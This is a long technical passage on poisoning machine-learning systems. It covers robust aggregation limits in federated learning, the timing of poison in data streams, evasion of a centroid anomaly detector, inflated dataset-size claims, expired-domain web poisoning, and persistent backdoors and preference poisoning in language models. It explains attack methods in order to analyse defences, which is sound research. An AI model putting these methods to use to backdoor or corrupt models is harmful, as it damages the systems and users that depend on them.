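So far, the tolerable fraction has been close to one half for all three robust rules. If half or more of the clients are malicious, no rule can guarantee anything, because the malicious group could pass for the honest one. The limit is lower when honest clients hold different kinds of data, as they usually do. For example, a phone that receives mostly invoices will send unusual updates to a shared spam filter, and the server cannot distinguish them from malicious updates.

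Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated how much this costs. They describe the differences between clients with two numbers, G and B. At every setting of the model's weights, the honest clients' gradients must satisfy

average squared distance from their mean ≤ G² + B² · (length of their mean)²

G² allows for differences that remain even when the honest gradients average zero. B² allows for further differences that grow with the average gradient. Allouah and colleagues then proved that a learning algorithm can offer a guarantee only if

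f / n < 1 / (2 + B²)

If B = 0, this is the usual one half. At B² = 2 it is a quarter, and at B² = 8 it is a tenth. Even below this limit, the error ε satisfies

ε ≥ (1 / 8λ) · G² · f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

Here n is the number of clients and f is the number of malicious ones. The error ε is the largest gap the algorithm allows between the final model's average loss over the honest clients and the lowest possible average loss over those clients. λ is a lower bound on the curvature of that average loss, which the theorem assumes is smooth and strongly convex.

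For 20 malicious clients out of 100, the last fraction in the formula is 0.33 when B = 0, 0.5 when B² = 1 and 1 when B² = 2. At B² = 3, the denominator reaches zero and no guarantee is possible. With the same aggregation rule, 20% malicious clients can therefore be tolerable in one federation but too many for any guarantee in another. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) still uses this limit.

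Allouah and colleagues also tested an extreme case, in which each of ten honest workers held images of a single digit. They added between one and nine malicious workers, which sent their gradients with the sign reversed. The server first mixed each update with its nearest neighbours, then applied the median, the trimmed mean, Krum or a fourth robust rule. All four rules failed once more than a quarter of the workers were malicious.

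Mixing updates before applying a robust rule makes the honest ones more alike, but it can also let malicious updates contaminate honest ones. One version, bucketing, first averages the updates in small groups. If 25 of 100 clients are malicious and the server averages in pairs, an unlucky grouping puts each malicious client in a different pair and contaminates 25 of the 50 pairs. As *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes, averaging in pairs lowers the worst-case breakdown point from 50% to 25%.

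Robustness is impossible if honest clients can differ without limit, so *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) still assumes a limit on these differences, although it relaxes several other common assumptions. A percentage that a defence is proved to tolerate therefore applies only when honest clients are as similar as the proof assumes.

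### When the plain average does better

The proofs that favour robust rules assume malicious clients can send anything. Peng and colleagues studied a weaker attacker, who flips labels on some clients but runs the training program honestly. Their motivating example is a group of users who mark spam as legitimate to mislead an organisation's filter. Against this attacker, the plain average can beat the robust rules if the honest clients' data differ enough.

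Their analysis compares two distances from the average of the honest clients' gradients. A is the largest distance of any poisoned client's gradient from that average, and ξ is the largest distance of any honest client's gradient from it. The errors in the following table apply if A is at most of the same order as ξ. Each error is the squared length of the gradient remaining after long training, with constant factors omitted.

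| Aggregation rule | Error |
|---|---|
| Mean | α²ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | α²ξ² / (1 − 2α)² |
| FABA | α²ξ² / (1 − 3α)² |
| Centered clipping | αξ² |

FABA repeatedly discards the update furthest from the average, and centered clipping limits how far each update can be from a reference point. The formula for the trimmed mean gives a value about 1.6 times that for the mean at α = 10%, and 25 times at 40%. Peng and colleagues also proved that no practical algorithm can do better than α²ξ² in order of magnitude when A and ξ are similar. A robust rule reduces the influence of honest clients with rare data as well as that of poisoned clients, and under these conditions the loss of honest influence outweighs the protection.

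The experiments used ten clients, one of which had flipped labels. When the clients' data were alike, a simple classifier trained on MNIST was clearly less accurate with the mean than with the robust rules, as Yin and colleagues also found. When each client held a single class, the mean was the most accurate of the five rules tested, both for that classifier and for neural networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. All the rules still lost accuracy compared with training without an attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues had reported that plain averaging resists poisoning well in realistic federated systems, but at ratios below 0.1%.

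Averaging has this advantage only if the attacker cannot send arbitrary updates. Blanchard and colleagues proved that plain averaging gives no protection if even one client can replace its training program. An operator who cannot rule that out has reason to use a robust aggregation rule despite its larger error under label poisoning, or at least to combine the average with a norm bound.

Model poisoning can also do more harm than data poisoning when the server uses a robust rule. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) compared the two at the same fraction of malicious clients. They measured stability, or how much the final model's loss on any example can change when one honest training example changes. Low stability can produce a model that does well on its training data but badly on new data.

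For one robust rule on convex problems, data poisoning by f of n clients worsens stability by an amount of order f/(n − f), which stays below 1 while fewer than half the clients are malicious. With arbitrary updates, the worst-case amount is at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)), which grows without limit as the malicious fraction approaches one half. At 49 malicious clients out of 100, the two expressions are about 0.96 and 4.9. The proof for arbitrary updates uses attackers who watch the honest clients' messages and change their behaviour when they detect the altered example, whereas data poisoners have to choose their data before training begins. The lower bound applies only when at least a third of the clients are malicious, so it doesn't show how large the gap is at the much smaller ratios of most real attacks.

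### The ratio needed to reach a given model

Suppose an attacker has a particular set of bad weights, w, in mind for the spam filter and wants training to end there. Gradient descent can stay at w only if the average gradient at w is zero. If ḡ is the average gradient of the clean messages at w, the poisoned messages have to cancel it, so the mean-shift formula gives

(1 − α)ḡ + αv = 0,  or  v = −ḡ / r

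where r is again the ratio of poisoned to clean messages. A smaller r requires a larger v, and whether the attacker can produce it depends on the gradients that data can generate.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned this into a threshold. For a linear classifier with two classes and the logistic loss, which is the loss in the spam filter, the attacker can reach w only if r is at least

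τ = max(w · ḡ / 0.278, 0)

The product w · ḡ is the sum of each weight times the corresponding entry of ḡ. If it is positive, training on the clean data would shrink the weights along w, and the attacker has to offset that. A poisoned message pushes the weights outward only if the model at w already classifies it as labelled, and its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. Each message's outward push, measured by the same product, is therefore at most about 0.278, however extreme the message is.

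The formula assumes that the attacker only adds examples and may give them any features and labels. If w · ḡ is also nonzero, the threshold is exact, so a good enough attack can reach w at any ratio above τ. Restricting the poisoned data can only make the attack harder. For neural networks, a version of the condition is still necessary but may not be sufficient.

Lu and colleagues measured the effect on a dataset of three points. For one target, τ was about 0.67, equivalent to poisoning 40% of the total. Their attack used r = 0.52 and failed to reach the target at every learning rate they tried. They then divided the target weights by 1.1, which lowered τ to about 0.51, and the same attack succeeded immediately.

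Dividing all the weights by 1.1 makes a classifier less confident but does not change which class it predicts, so the unreachable target and the reachable one made identical predictions. The threshold limits which weights an attacker can produce exactly, but it is little indication of how much an attacker can reduce accuracy with other weights.

The larger experiments confirm this. For a linear classifier on MNIST, Lu and colleagues chose target weights that would cut accuracy by 71 percentage points, and estimated τ at 1.15 using the two-class formula. The threshold they could prove for ten classes is about four times lower, at roughly 0.29. Their attack missed the target weights at r = 3% and 10%, but still cut accuracy by 23 and 64 points, respectively.

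Those attacks relied partly on pixel values outside the normal range. When Lu and colleagues restricted the poisoned images to the range of the clean ones, the losses fell to 11 points at 3% and 27 points at 10%. Least-squares regression models have no threshold if the data can take any value, because a single example can then produce a gradient of any size. In an experiment with such a model, the attack reached its target at every ratio tested, and the poisoned points lay further from the clean data at smaller ratios.

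## When the poison arrives in a stream

Unlike a plain average, a learner that updates on each input as it arrives usually gives some inputs more weight than others. If an attacker supplies 1% of the stream, those inputs can therefore account for nearly a tenth of the final model or almost none of it, depending on when they arrive.

The simplest case is a model with a single weight, w, and a quadratic loss. The loss on an input x is (h/2)(w − x)², so the gradient is h(w − x). The constant h is the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the gradient grows as w moves away from x. If η is the learner's step size, one step of gradient descent gives

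w_new = w_old − ηh(w_old − x) = (1 − ηh) · w_old + ηh · x

The input enters the model with weight ηh, and every later step multiplies that weight by (1 − ηh), so after k more steps it is ηh(1 − ηh)^k.

Suppose ηh is 0.01 and ten of the 1,000 inputs in a stream are poisoned. The table shows the total weight of the ten poisoned inputs in the final model, where a fresh input (one that has just arrived) has a weight of 1. All 1,000 inputs together have a weight of about 100.

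| Position of the ten poisoned inputs | Summed weight | Share of the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Last ten steps | 9.6 | 9.6% |
| Evenly spaced, with one at the last step | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| Random (average) | 1.0 | 1% |
| First ten steps | 0.0005 | 0.0005% |

The poisoning ratio is 1% in every row, but it equals the attacker's average share of the model only if the poisoned inputs are placed at random. Moving the ten poisoned inputs from the start of the stream to the end makes them about 21,000 times as influential.

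With these settings, an input loses half its weight every 69 steps, so the last 69 inputs make up half of the model. In a stream of 1,000 inputs they are 6.9% of the total, and in a stream of a million they are 0.007%. An attacker who can choose when to insert poison therefore needs to poison a smaller fraction of the stream as it gets longer.

Position ceases to matter if the step size at step t is 1/(ht). The update is then

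w_new = (1 − 1/t) · w_old + (1/t) · x

An input that arrives at step t enters with a weight of 1/t. The following steps multiply that weight by t/(t + 1), then (t + 1)/(t + 2), and so on up to (T − 1)/T, where T is the length of the stream. The product is 1/T, so all inputs end up with equal weight and w is their ordinary average. Ten poisoned inputs out of 1,000 then carry 1% of the total weight in w, wherever they appear in the stream.

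If the step size is instead c/(ht), the final weight of the input at step t is roughly proportional to t^(c − 1), so late inputs count more when c is above 1 and early ones count more when it is below 1. At c = 0.5, the input at step 4 ends up with about ten times the weight of the one at step 400. Operators usually choose the step size for reasons unrelated to security, but their choice determines which part of the stream is worth attacking.

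Even when poison is placed at random positions, its effect depends on the length of training as well as the poisoning ratio. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* finds that late in training, and for small ratios, the weights of the poisoned model differ from those of a clean one by ε · ψ(T), where ε is the poisoning ratio and ψ(T) depends on how long training has lasted.

### The best positions in a stream

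Wang and Chaudhuri searched for the positions where poison does the most damage. They trained linear classifiers on streams of 400 examples from four datasets: handwritten digits, pictures of footwear, spam, and synthetic points. Their attacker could alter at most K examples and knew the training algorithm, any defences, and the whole stream in advance, including its order.

They gave the attacker one of two goals. In the semi-online setting, only the errors of the final classifier count, as when a developer trains on a stream and then releases the result. In the fully-online setting, the errors of every classifier along the way count, as they would for a spam filter that is in use while it learns. They also tried three schedules for the step size, and found that the best positions depended on both the goal and the schedule:

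| Step size | Semi-online | Fully-online |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End | Start, or spread out |
| Falling as 1/√t | End | Start, or spread out |
| Falling as 1/t | Start | Start |

With a constant step size, the semi-online attacker prefers to poison the end of the stream, for the same reason as in the quadratic example. A fully-online attacker gains from poisoning early because the damage then affects more of the later classifiers.

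The last row need not conflict with the calculation for 1/(ht), where position made no difference, because the step sizes in this experiment were smaller, at 0.5/t for the spam data and 0.25/t for the rest. For a quadratic loss, c is then 0.5h or 0.25h. Unless the curvature h exceeds 2 or 4 respectively, c is below 1 and the formula also predicts that poison has more effect at the start. The formula is only a guide here, because the experiment used the logistic loss with a penalty on large weights.

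Wang and Chaudhuri compared their attacks with two simpler ones that ignored order. One made poisoned examples with an older method designed for fixed datasets and put them at random positions. The other flipped labels at the start, at the end or at random positions, and the researchers kept the best result. At the same K, neither did as much damage as the best attack designed for streams. Part of that advantage must come from better-crafted examples, because the label-flipping attack did worse even when it could also use the start or end of the stream.

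The learner was most vulnerable when its step size fell as 1/t, and the final classifier was easier to attack than the whole sequence. Wang and Chaudhuri attribute this to the classifier's heavy dependence on a few inputs in these cases. They suggested averaging all the models from the second half of training, but did not test it. In the quadratic example, averaging the last 500 models would cut the summed weight of the last ten inputs from 9.6 to about 0.1. The attacker would then do best to poison inputs just after the halfway point, where ten inputs have a summed weight of about 2.0. Averaging would therefore reduce the attacker's maximum effect by a factor of nearly five.

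Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023) point out in *Attacks on Online Learners* that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker knows the entire stream in advance. They studied an attacker who sees each batch as it arrives and shifts its labels towards the predictions of another model, the target. With good calibration, an attacker who looked only one step ahead could do about as well as one who knew the whole stream.

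Their main attacker alters all the labels in every batch, so the poisoning ratio is 100% throughout. How far it moves the labels depends on C, a penalty on large changes. For a linear model and very large batches, the learner settles at a fraction 1/(1 + C) of the way from the correct model to the target. If the target is the exact opposite of the correct model, accuracy drops abruptly from perfect to zero as C falls below 1, because the learner then settles past the halfway point.

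Small batches make the learner more vulnerable. Against the attacker who looks one step ahead, the fraction for batches of P examples is

1 / (1 + C · P/(P + 2))

on average, if the inputs follow a normal distribution. At C = 1, this is 75% for single examples, 55% for batches of ten and close to 50% for very large batches. All three learners face the same poisoning ratio and the same cost.

### When 10% is harmless and when it is not

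*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studies a learner that filters out suspicious examples. The simplest filter rejects any example whose feature vector has too large a norm. Wang and colleagues proved that this does little to stop an attacker who can insert examples anywhere in the stream and wants the final model to match a target. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs grows only logarithmically with the required precision, so each extra decimal place requires a fixed number of additional examples.

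The Slab defence was the best filter they tested. It draws a line through the average examples of the two classes, computed from data known to be clean, and rejects any example too far from its own class's average along that line. In some cases this made the attack impossible while letting through 70% to 80% of the clean examples.

They also showed that the same ratio can have very different effects on different tasks. In two constructed tasks, the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, and both learners use the same step size and limit on length. One task has a single feature, either +1 or −1, and the label is its sign. The attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples, because the learner can learn the whole rule from any one of them.

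The other task has 10,000 features, and each clean example involves only one of them. With probability above 99%, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. This is possible because a clean example can change only one weight, by at most 1. A poisoned example of the same length can change all 10,000 weights by up to 0.01 each, for a total change of 100 that ten clean examples cannot undo.

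Real data showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues placed poisoned examples at random positions in the stream, making up 10% of it, and let the attacker see only what had already arrived. On a breast cancer dataset with nine features, clean examples soon corrected the damage. On film reviews with 100 features, learners with weak filters made more errors than there were poisoned examples.

### A detector with a cap on the attacker's traffic

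Some security systems learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything unusual. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that keeps the average, or centre, of its training points and flags any new point more than a fixed radius away. The attacker wants a particular malicious request outside this radius to pass as normal. The best method is to send points just inside the boundary in the direction of that request. Each point moves the centre slightly towards the request, and the boundary moves with it.

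If the detector starts with n training points and the attacker sends i points in a row, the displacement D of the centre, measured in radii, is

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)  if the detector keeps all its data

D = i/n  if the detector has a fixed window of n points

These are the two kinds of step size from the quadratic example. A detector that keeps all its data behaves like the learner with step size 1/(ht), and one with a fixed window behaves like the learner with a constant ηh of 1/n. (In this version, each new point replaces a copy of the current average. If it replaces a random old point instead, the formula holds on average.)

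With n = 1,000, an attacker needs at least 6,389 points to move the centre by two radii if the detector keeps all its data, but only 2,000 if it uses a window. For five radii, the numbers are 147,413 and 5,000. Keeping all the data is much safer, but the detector then adapts slowly when legitimate traffic changes, so operators use windows.

Those formulas place no limit on the attacker's share of traffic. Kloft and Laskov then supposed that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and from an honest source otherwise, so that ν is the poisoning ratio. For a detector with a fixed window, the expected displacement after i points of either kind is

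E(D) = (1 − c) · ν / (1 − ν),  with c = (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i

As i grows, c shrinks towards zero, so the expected displacement does not exceed ν/(1 − ν), however long the attack lasts. For an attacker with 5% of the traffic, the limit is 0.053 radii.

The ceiling equals r, the ratio of poisoned to clean inputs. The attacker pulls the centre outward by one radius in a share ν of the steps, and honest points pull it back by D on average in the remaining 1 − ν, with both pulls scaled by 1/n. The pulls balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so D = ν/(1 − ν) = r.

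This result assumes that the detector goes on learning from every honest point, even those that fall outside the shifted boundary. If it rejects them, the pull back towards the true centre weakens. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a safeguard that stops the learning and restores a safe state whenever the rate of false alarms exceeds a limit φ. The ceiling becomes

(ν + φ(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − φ))

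which is 0.058 radii for ν = 5% and φ = 0.5%, hardly more than before.

They tested the theory on recorded web requests and 20 types of exploit. Depending on the exploit, the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. For one exploit with a calculated threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attack succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%.

But the cap has to hold at every moment. Suppose a detector with a window of 1,000 points receives 20,000 points in a week, and an attacker sends 5% of them. If the attacker's points arrive at random, the expected displacement stays below 0.053 radii. If the attacker sends all 1,000 in a row, the centre moves by a full radius, about 19 times as far, and any exploit in the test would get through. The attacker only needs to get in once, so the attack can succeed even though honest traffic later moves the centre back.

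### Choosing inputs or getting them at random

An attacker who can choose when to poison may also be able to choose which honest inputs to replace. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017) shows how much this matters by comparing two kinds of attack. In p-tampering, each training example independently comes under the attacker's control with probability p, as in Valiant's model, but the attacker can replace it only with a correctly labelled example. In p-budget attacks, the attacker chooses up to a fraction p of the examples to replace, also with correct labels.

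Choosing positions is harmless if the attacker must decide before seeing the example there. The choice then doesn't depend on the example's content, so the examples the attacker leaves alone are an ordinary random sample. Since the replacements are correctly labelled, they never contradict the true rule. At p = 1%, a learner that finds a rule consistent with all 10,000 messages therefore has at least the guarantee it would get from 9,900 clean ones. At p = 90%, it still has at least the guarantee for 1,000 clean messages. The same reasoning covers p-tampering. The proof requires that some rule available to the learner fits the clean data perfectly.

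An attacker who sees each example before deciding whether to replace it can remove a whole category from the training data. Suppose mail comes in 200 equally common kinds, one of which is tax notices. At p = 1%, the attacker can replace every tax notice with a message of another kind and will almost certainly have budget left, because tax notices are 0.5% of the mail. However much data the learner gets, none of it includes a tax notice, so it has to guess whether they are spam. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove in this way that for every p above zero, some learnable problem can no longer be learned to arbitrary accuracy. The damage in the proof is small, though, because a wrong guess here affects only 0.5% of the mail.

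Attackers who have seen all the data can do far more harm to a single target than those who don't know the future examples. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) consider an attacker who reads all m training examples before replacing any. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about √m correctly labelled replacements are enough to make a chosen failure almost certain, such as the misclassification of one particular message, if it already had some small chance of happening with clean data. That is 1% of the data for 10,000 examples and 0.1% for a million. Their earlier p-tampering attacks, in which the attacker doesn't know the future examples, raised the error only in proportion to p.

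The proof shows that suitable replacements exist, but not how to find them quickly. An attacker on a live stream also cannot go back to change an example that the learner has already used. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) defines both online and offline attackers with a looser budget that limits only the expected number of changes. Such an attacker can change little in most streams and a lot in the few where an attack would be worthwhile.

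### Measuring an attack in months

Written as formulas, the duration and earliness that Wang and Feizi propose instead of a count are

duration = t_last − t_first + 1

earliness = t_end − t_first + 1

Here t_first and t_last are the dates of the first and last poisoned examples, and t_end is the end of data collection. Clean examples that the attacker removes also count as poisoned.

Wang and Feizi designed a defence against this kind of attack, called temporal aggregation. Every month, the operator trains a new classifier on the data from the last n months. To classify an input, the system takes a majority vote among the k most recent classifiers. An attack that lasts τ months can affect at most τ + n − 1 classifiers. With n = 1 and k = 24, a six-month attack can corrupt six votes. If the other 18 votes split 13 to 5 between two categories, the attacker can raise the losing category to at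 most 11 votes, so the prediction doesn't change.

Wang and Feizi tested temporal aggregation on 191,939 news headlines that HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017. The task was to assign each headline to one of 41 categories, using only data from earlier months. The best baseline, a single classifier trained on the latest month, was right 54% of the time. Temporal aggregation with n = 1 and k = 24 was almost as accurate. For a sizable share of the headlines, its predictions provably withstood attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

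Six months contain about 16,000 headlines on average, or 8% of the dataset. The guarantee holds even if the attacker replaces all of them and adds a million more. Wang and Feizi note that defences based on counting may tolerate poisoning of no more than 0.1% of the dataset.

The defence works best when old data is of little use. Training on twelve months instead of one lowered accuracy on world news from 59% to 26%, but raised it on travel from 52% to 62%. A larger n also weakens the defence against attacks of a given duration, because each poisoned month reaches more classifiers.

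A guarantee based on time is weak against slow attacks. An attacker who plants one headline a month for two years contributes only 24 examples, about 0.01% of the dataset, but the attack lasts 24 months and reaches all 24 classifiers. The guarantee then no longer applies, even though a single headline may not be enough to change a classifier's vote. Wang and Feizi suggest that operators can limit the attack's duration and the number of poisoned examples together. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, lists gradual poisoning over many learning cycles among the problems that still need research.

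### Can attackers forge the dates?

Both measures assume that every poisoned example is dated within the period when the attacker was active. Wang and Feizi allow some manipulation within that limit. For instance, the attacker can time each insertion, or give a clean example a newer date by blocking somebody's upload and submitting the same item later.

Whether the assumption is realistic depends on who writes the date. The sender of an email writes its "Date" header, so a spam filter would have to use the time its own server received the message. In federated learning, the server can record when an update arrives, but it must rely on the client to report when the client collected the data, and a malicious client can report any date.

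Data from the web is harder to date. Many large datasets are lists of web addresses, and developers download the content later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that an attacker can buy expired domains and replace the content at those addresses. If the dataset records the date of the original page, the new content appears to be years older than the attack. This greatly overstates the poison's earliness, and the operator may assign the poison to a month that seemed safe.

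Operators can prevent this by dating each item from when they first downloaded it, one of the options Wang and Feizi mention. This works for an organisation that has collected data continuously for years and kept its own copies. A developer who downloads ten years of web pages in one week would have to give them all nearly the same date, so temporal aggregation could not divide them into separate periods.

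### Poison that later training does not remove

In the quadratic example, poison at the start of the stream had almost no effect on the final model. But early poison fades only if later inputs update the same weights. In the daily spam filter, a message changes only the weights of the words it contains. Suppose an attacker teaches the filter that an invented word indicates legitimate mail. If no honest message ever contains the word, no later gradient changes its weight. The curvature h is zero for that weight, so the factor (1 − ηh) is 1 at every step, and the poison lasts until the operator retrains the filter or shrinks all its weights.

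A backdoor in a language model can persist in the same way if its trigger never occurs in clean text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted a backdoor at different points in pretraining, the initial phase of training on general text. At every point, the backdoor worked reliably after four poisoned batches, however much clean data the model had already seen. Further pretraining on clean data did not remove it. The experiment used the same low learning rate at every point to isolate the effect of the clean data, so it does not show how the timing of the poison matters when the rate changes during training, as it normally does.

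Poison that changes a model's ordinary preferences fades more. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted text in public discussions to make models favour one of two rival entities. When this text made up 0.1% of the tokens, it raised the smallest model's preference for the favoured entity by 18.6 percentage points. After instruction tuning, a later phase of training that teaches a model to follow requests, the increase fell to 7.4 points, about 40% of the original. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% of the effect remained.

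*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) treats persistence as separate from how well an attack works at first. It distinguishes poison that survives defences, poison that survives further training and poison that carries over to new tasks.

Recent work on continual learning, in which a model learns tasks one after another, also describes attackers by when they are active. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies an attacker who can access the data for only one task and targets models that keep no examples from earlier tasks. If the attacker poisons all the data for one of ten equal-sized tasks, the poisoning ratio is 10% over the whole run but 100% while the model learns that task. The paper points out that most standard defences are unsuitable for continual learning because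 they assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned.

*BadGCL* (2026) considers models that learn continually from graphs, which are networks of linked items such as users or documents. The attacker can poison data only during an early window and must choose a trigger that will still work after a series of clean updates. This requires a good forecast of later training, but the poisoning ratio over the whole run keeps falling as clean data arrives, even if the backdoor works as well as it did when the poisoning stopped.

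## From the share of clients to the share of an update

An attacker on a data stream may be able to choose when to send poisoned data, but a malicious client in a cross-device federated system usually has to wait until the server selects it. The effect of its update then depends on the weight the server gives it and on what the other clients send, in that round and later. An attacker with 0.1% of the clients can therefore contribute nothing to the update in one round and most of it in the next.

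### How many malicious clients are in a round

Suppose M of N clients are malicious and the server picks n of them at random for a round. The number X of malicious clients in the round then follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(X = k) = C(M, k) · C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If N is much larger than n, picking one client barely changes the mix of those that remain, and the simpler binomial distribution is a close approximation:

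P(X = k) ≈ C(n, k) · α^k · (1 − α)^(n − k)

The ratio α is M/N, the malicious share of the whole population. The chance that a round contains at least one malicious client is about 1 − (1 − α)^n. For rounds of 50 clients, this gives:

| Malicious share of all clients | Chance of at least one in a round | Frequency of such rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 2 in 5 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 1 in 20 |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1 in 200 |

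The round ratio is the malicious share of the clients in one round, and here it can only be a multiple of 2%. At a population ratio of 0.01%, the round ratio is zero in 199 rounds out of 200 and nearly always 2% in the remaining one. Over 10,000 rounds, this attacker still takes part about 50 times.

Larger rounds include the attacker more often but dilute each malicious update more. With 1,000 clients per round, an attacker who controls 0.01% of the clients takes part in 9.5% of the rounds, usually with a round ratio of 0.1%. The average round ratio over a long run equals the population ratio, whatever the round size.

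### When a round exceeds the defence's limit

Round size matters much more if the server uses a robust aggregation rule, because such rules assume a maximum number of malicious clients per round. The table shows how many rounds out of 500 would exceed Krum's limit on average, according to the binomial formula.

| Clients per round | Krum's limit | Rounds over the limit at α = 10% | Rounds over the limit at α = 20% |
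|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 (30%) | 6 | 60 |
| 20 | 8 (40%) | 0.03 | 5 |
| 50 | 23 (46%) | practically 0 | 0.004 |

When 20% of all clients are malicious and each round samples ten, 12% of the rounds contain four or more malicious clients. Krum tolerates only three in a round of ten, so its guarantee does not cover those rounds, even though the population ratio is below Krum's 30% limit. The attack may still fail there, and later rounds may repair the damage if it succeeds, but a proof that assumes at most three malicious clients in every round does not apply to the run.

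Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how large the rounds must be to avoid this. Suppose that training lasts T rounds, that the server selects n clients in each, and that its aggregation rule tolerates b malicious ones. With probability at least p, no round exceeds the limit if

n ≥ ln(T / (1 − p)) / D(b/n, α)

or if the server selects every client. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

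D(x, α) = x · ln(x/α) + (1 − x) · ln((1 − x)/(1 − α))

A rule can work with fewer clients per round as the share x of malicious clients it tolerates rises further above the population ratio α. The number of rounds has little effect because it appears only inside a logarithm. For 150 clients, 15 of them malicious, Allouah and colleagues calculated that a 99% guarantee over 500 rounds requires at least 26 clients per round and a tolerance of 11 malicious clients. Over 1,500 rounds, it requires at least 29 clients per round and a tolerance of 13.

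To protect against malicious clients that make up 10% of the population, a rule must therefore tolerate about 42% malicious clients in a round. The condition is somewhat conservative, but the exact hypergeometric formula still gives a tolerance of nine out of 26, or 35%, for the shorter run. The extra tolerance also raises the error bound for rules such as the trimmed mean, because the part of the bound due to malicious clients grows in proportion to b/n, even in rounds that contain none of them.

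Sampling more clients per round reduces the error up to a point. If 20% of 1,000 clients are malicious, the formulas in the paper require at least 57 clients per round for any guarantee over 500 rounds. Above about 186 clients per round, the order of magnitude of the error no longer improves. In an experiment on handwritten characters with 30 malicious clients out of 150, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round.

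### Weighting clients by their data

Many servers give a client's update more weight if the client has more data. Suppose that a fraction α of the clients are malicious and the server counts each of them as holding s times as much data as the average honest client. If honest clients hold m examples on average, the malicious clients count for αN · s · m examples and the honest ones for (1 − α)N · m. The malicious share of the total weight is therefore

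ω = αs / (αs + 1 − α)

For α = 0.1% and s = 100, ω is 0.1/1.099, or about 9.1%. For the malicious clients together to hold half the weight, each would have to count for 999 times as much data as the average honest client.

The share in a single round can be much higher. If one of 50 selected clients is malicious and counts for 100 times as much data as each other client, it has 100/149, or 67%, of that round's weight. But at α = 0.1%, 95% of rounds contain no malicious client, so the attacker's average share per round is only 3.3%. This is lower than 9.1% because the server divides by each round's own total, so a round with a malicious client counts no more than any other.

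A malicious client doesn't need this much data if the server accepts whatever dataset size the client declares. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) calls lying about this size a weight attack, and points out that privacy prevents the server from checking it. A client with little data, or a normal amount, can declare far more than it has. Bounding the length of updates does not stop this, because the server checks an update's length before multiplying the update by its weight.

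Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, tested what happens when one client declares ten million examples. In one experiment, 100 clients shared the 60,000 training images of MNIST, so the client declaring ten million had over 99% of the total weight. Accuracy soon fell, whether the server used the weighted average, median or trimmed mean. A weighted median is the value with half the weight on either side, so a client with more than half the weight can set the median alone.

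Ignoring the declared sizes removes the problem, but it made the model less accurate when all clients were honest, especially with the median. Portnoy and colleagues therefore proposed a cap U on the size counted for each client. The operator chooses the fraction α of clients that may be malicious and the maximum share α* of the weight that the aggregation rule can tolerate. The server picks the largest U for which the fraction α of clients with the most data holds no more than α* of the total weight, so malicious clients cannot exceed α* even if they are all among the largest.

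For example, suppose that 90 clients have 100 examples each, nine have 1,000 each, and a liar claims to have ten million. With α = 10% and α* = 50%, the ten largest clients together may count for no more than the other 90, who hold 9,000 examples, so the cap is 900 examples per client. The nine large honest clients are each counted as having 900 examples instead of 1,000, and the liar's share falls from 99.8% to 5%. If α* were 25%, the cap would be 300, which would limit the liar more but also ignore more of the real differences in size between honest clients.

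In the experiments, α was 10% and α* was 50%. With no attackers, the capped weights worked about as well as the true ones. With the cap and either the median or the trimmed mean, training withstood an attack in which 10% of the clients declared a million examples each. Portnoy and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, the server can set the cap from a large enough random sample of the clients' declarations.

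*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) treats the weights as quantities to learn during training, so that they do not depend only on declared sizes.

### One client with a large update

If the server neither bounds updates nor uses a robust rule, a client can make up for a small weight by sending a larger update. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, showed early on how much a single client could achieve this way. They trained a classifier on pictures of clothing with ten clients, one of them malicious, all taking part in every round. The attacker wanted the shared model to classify one particular sandal as a sneaker.

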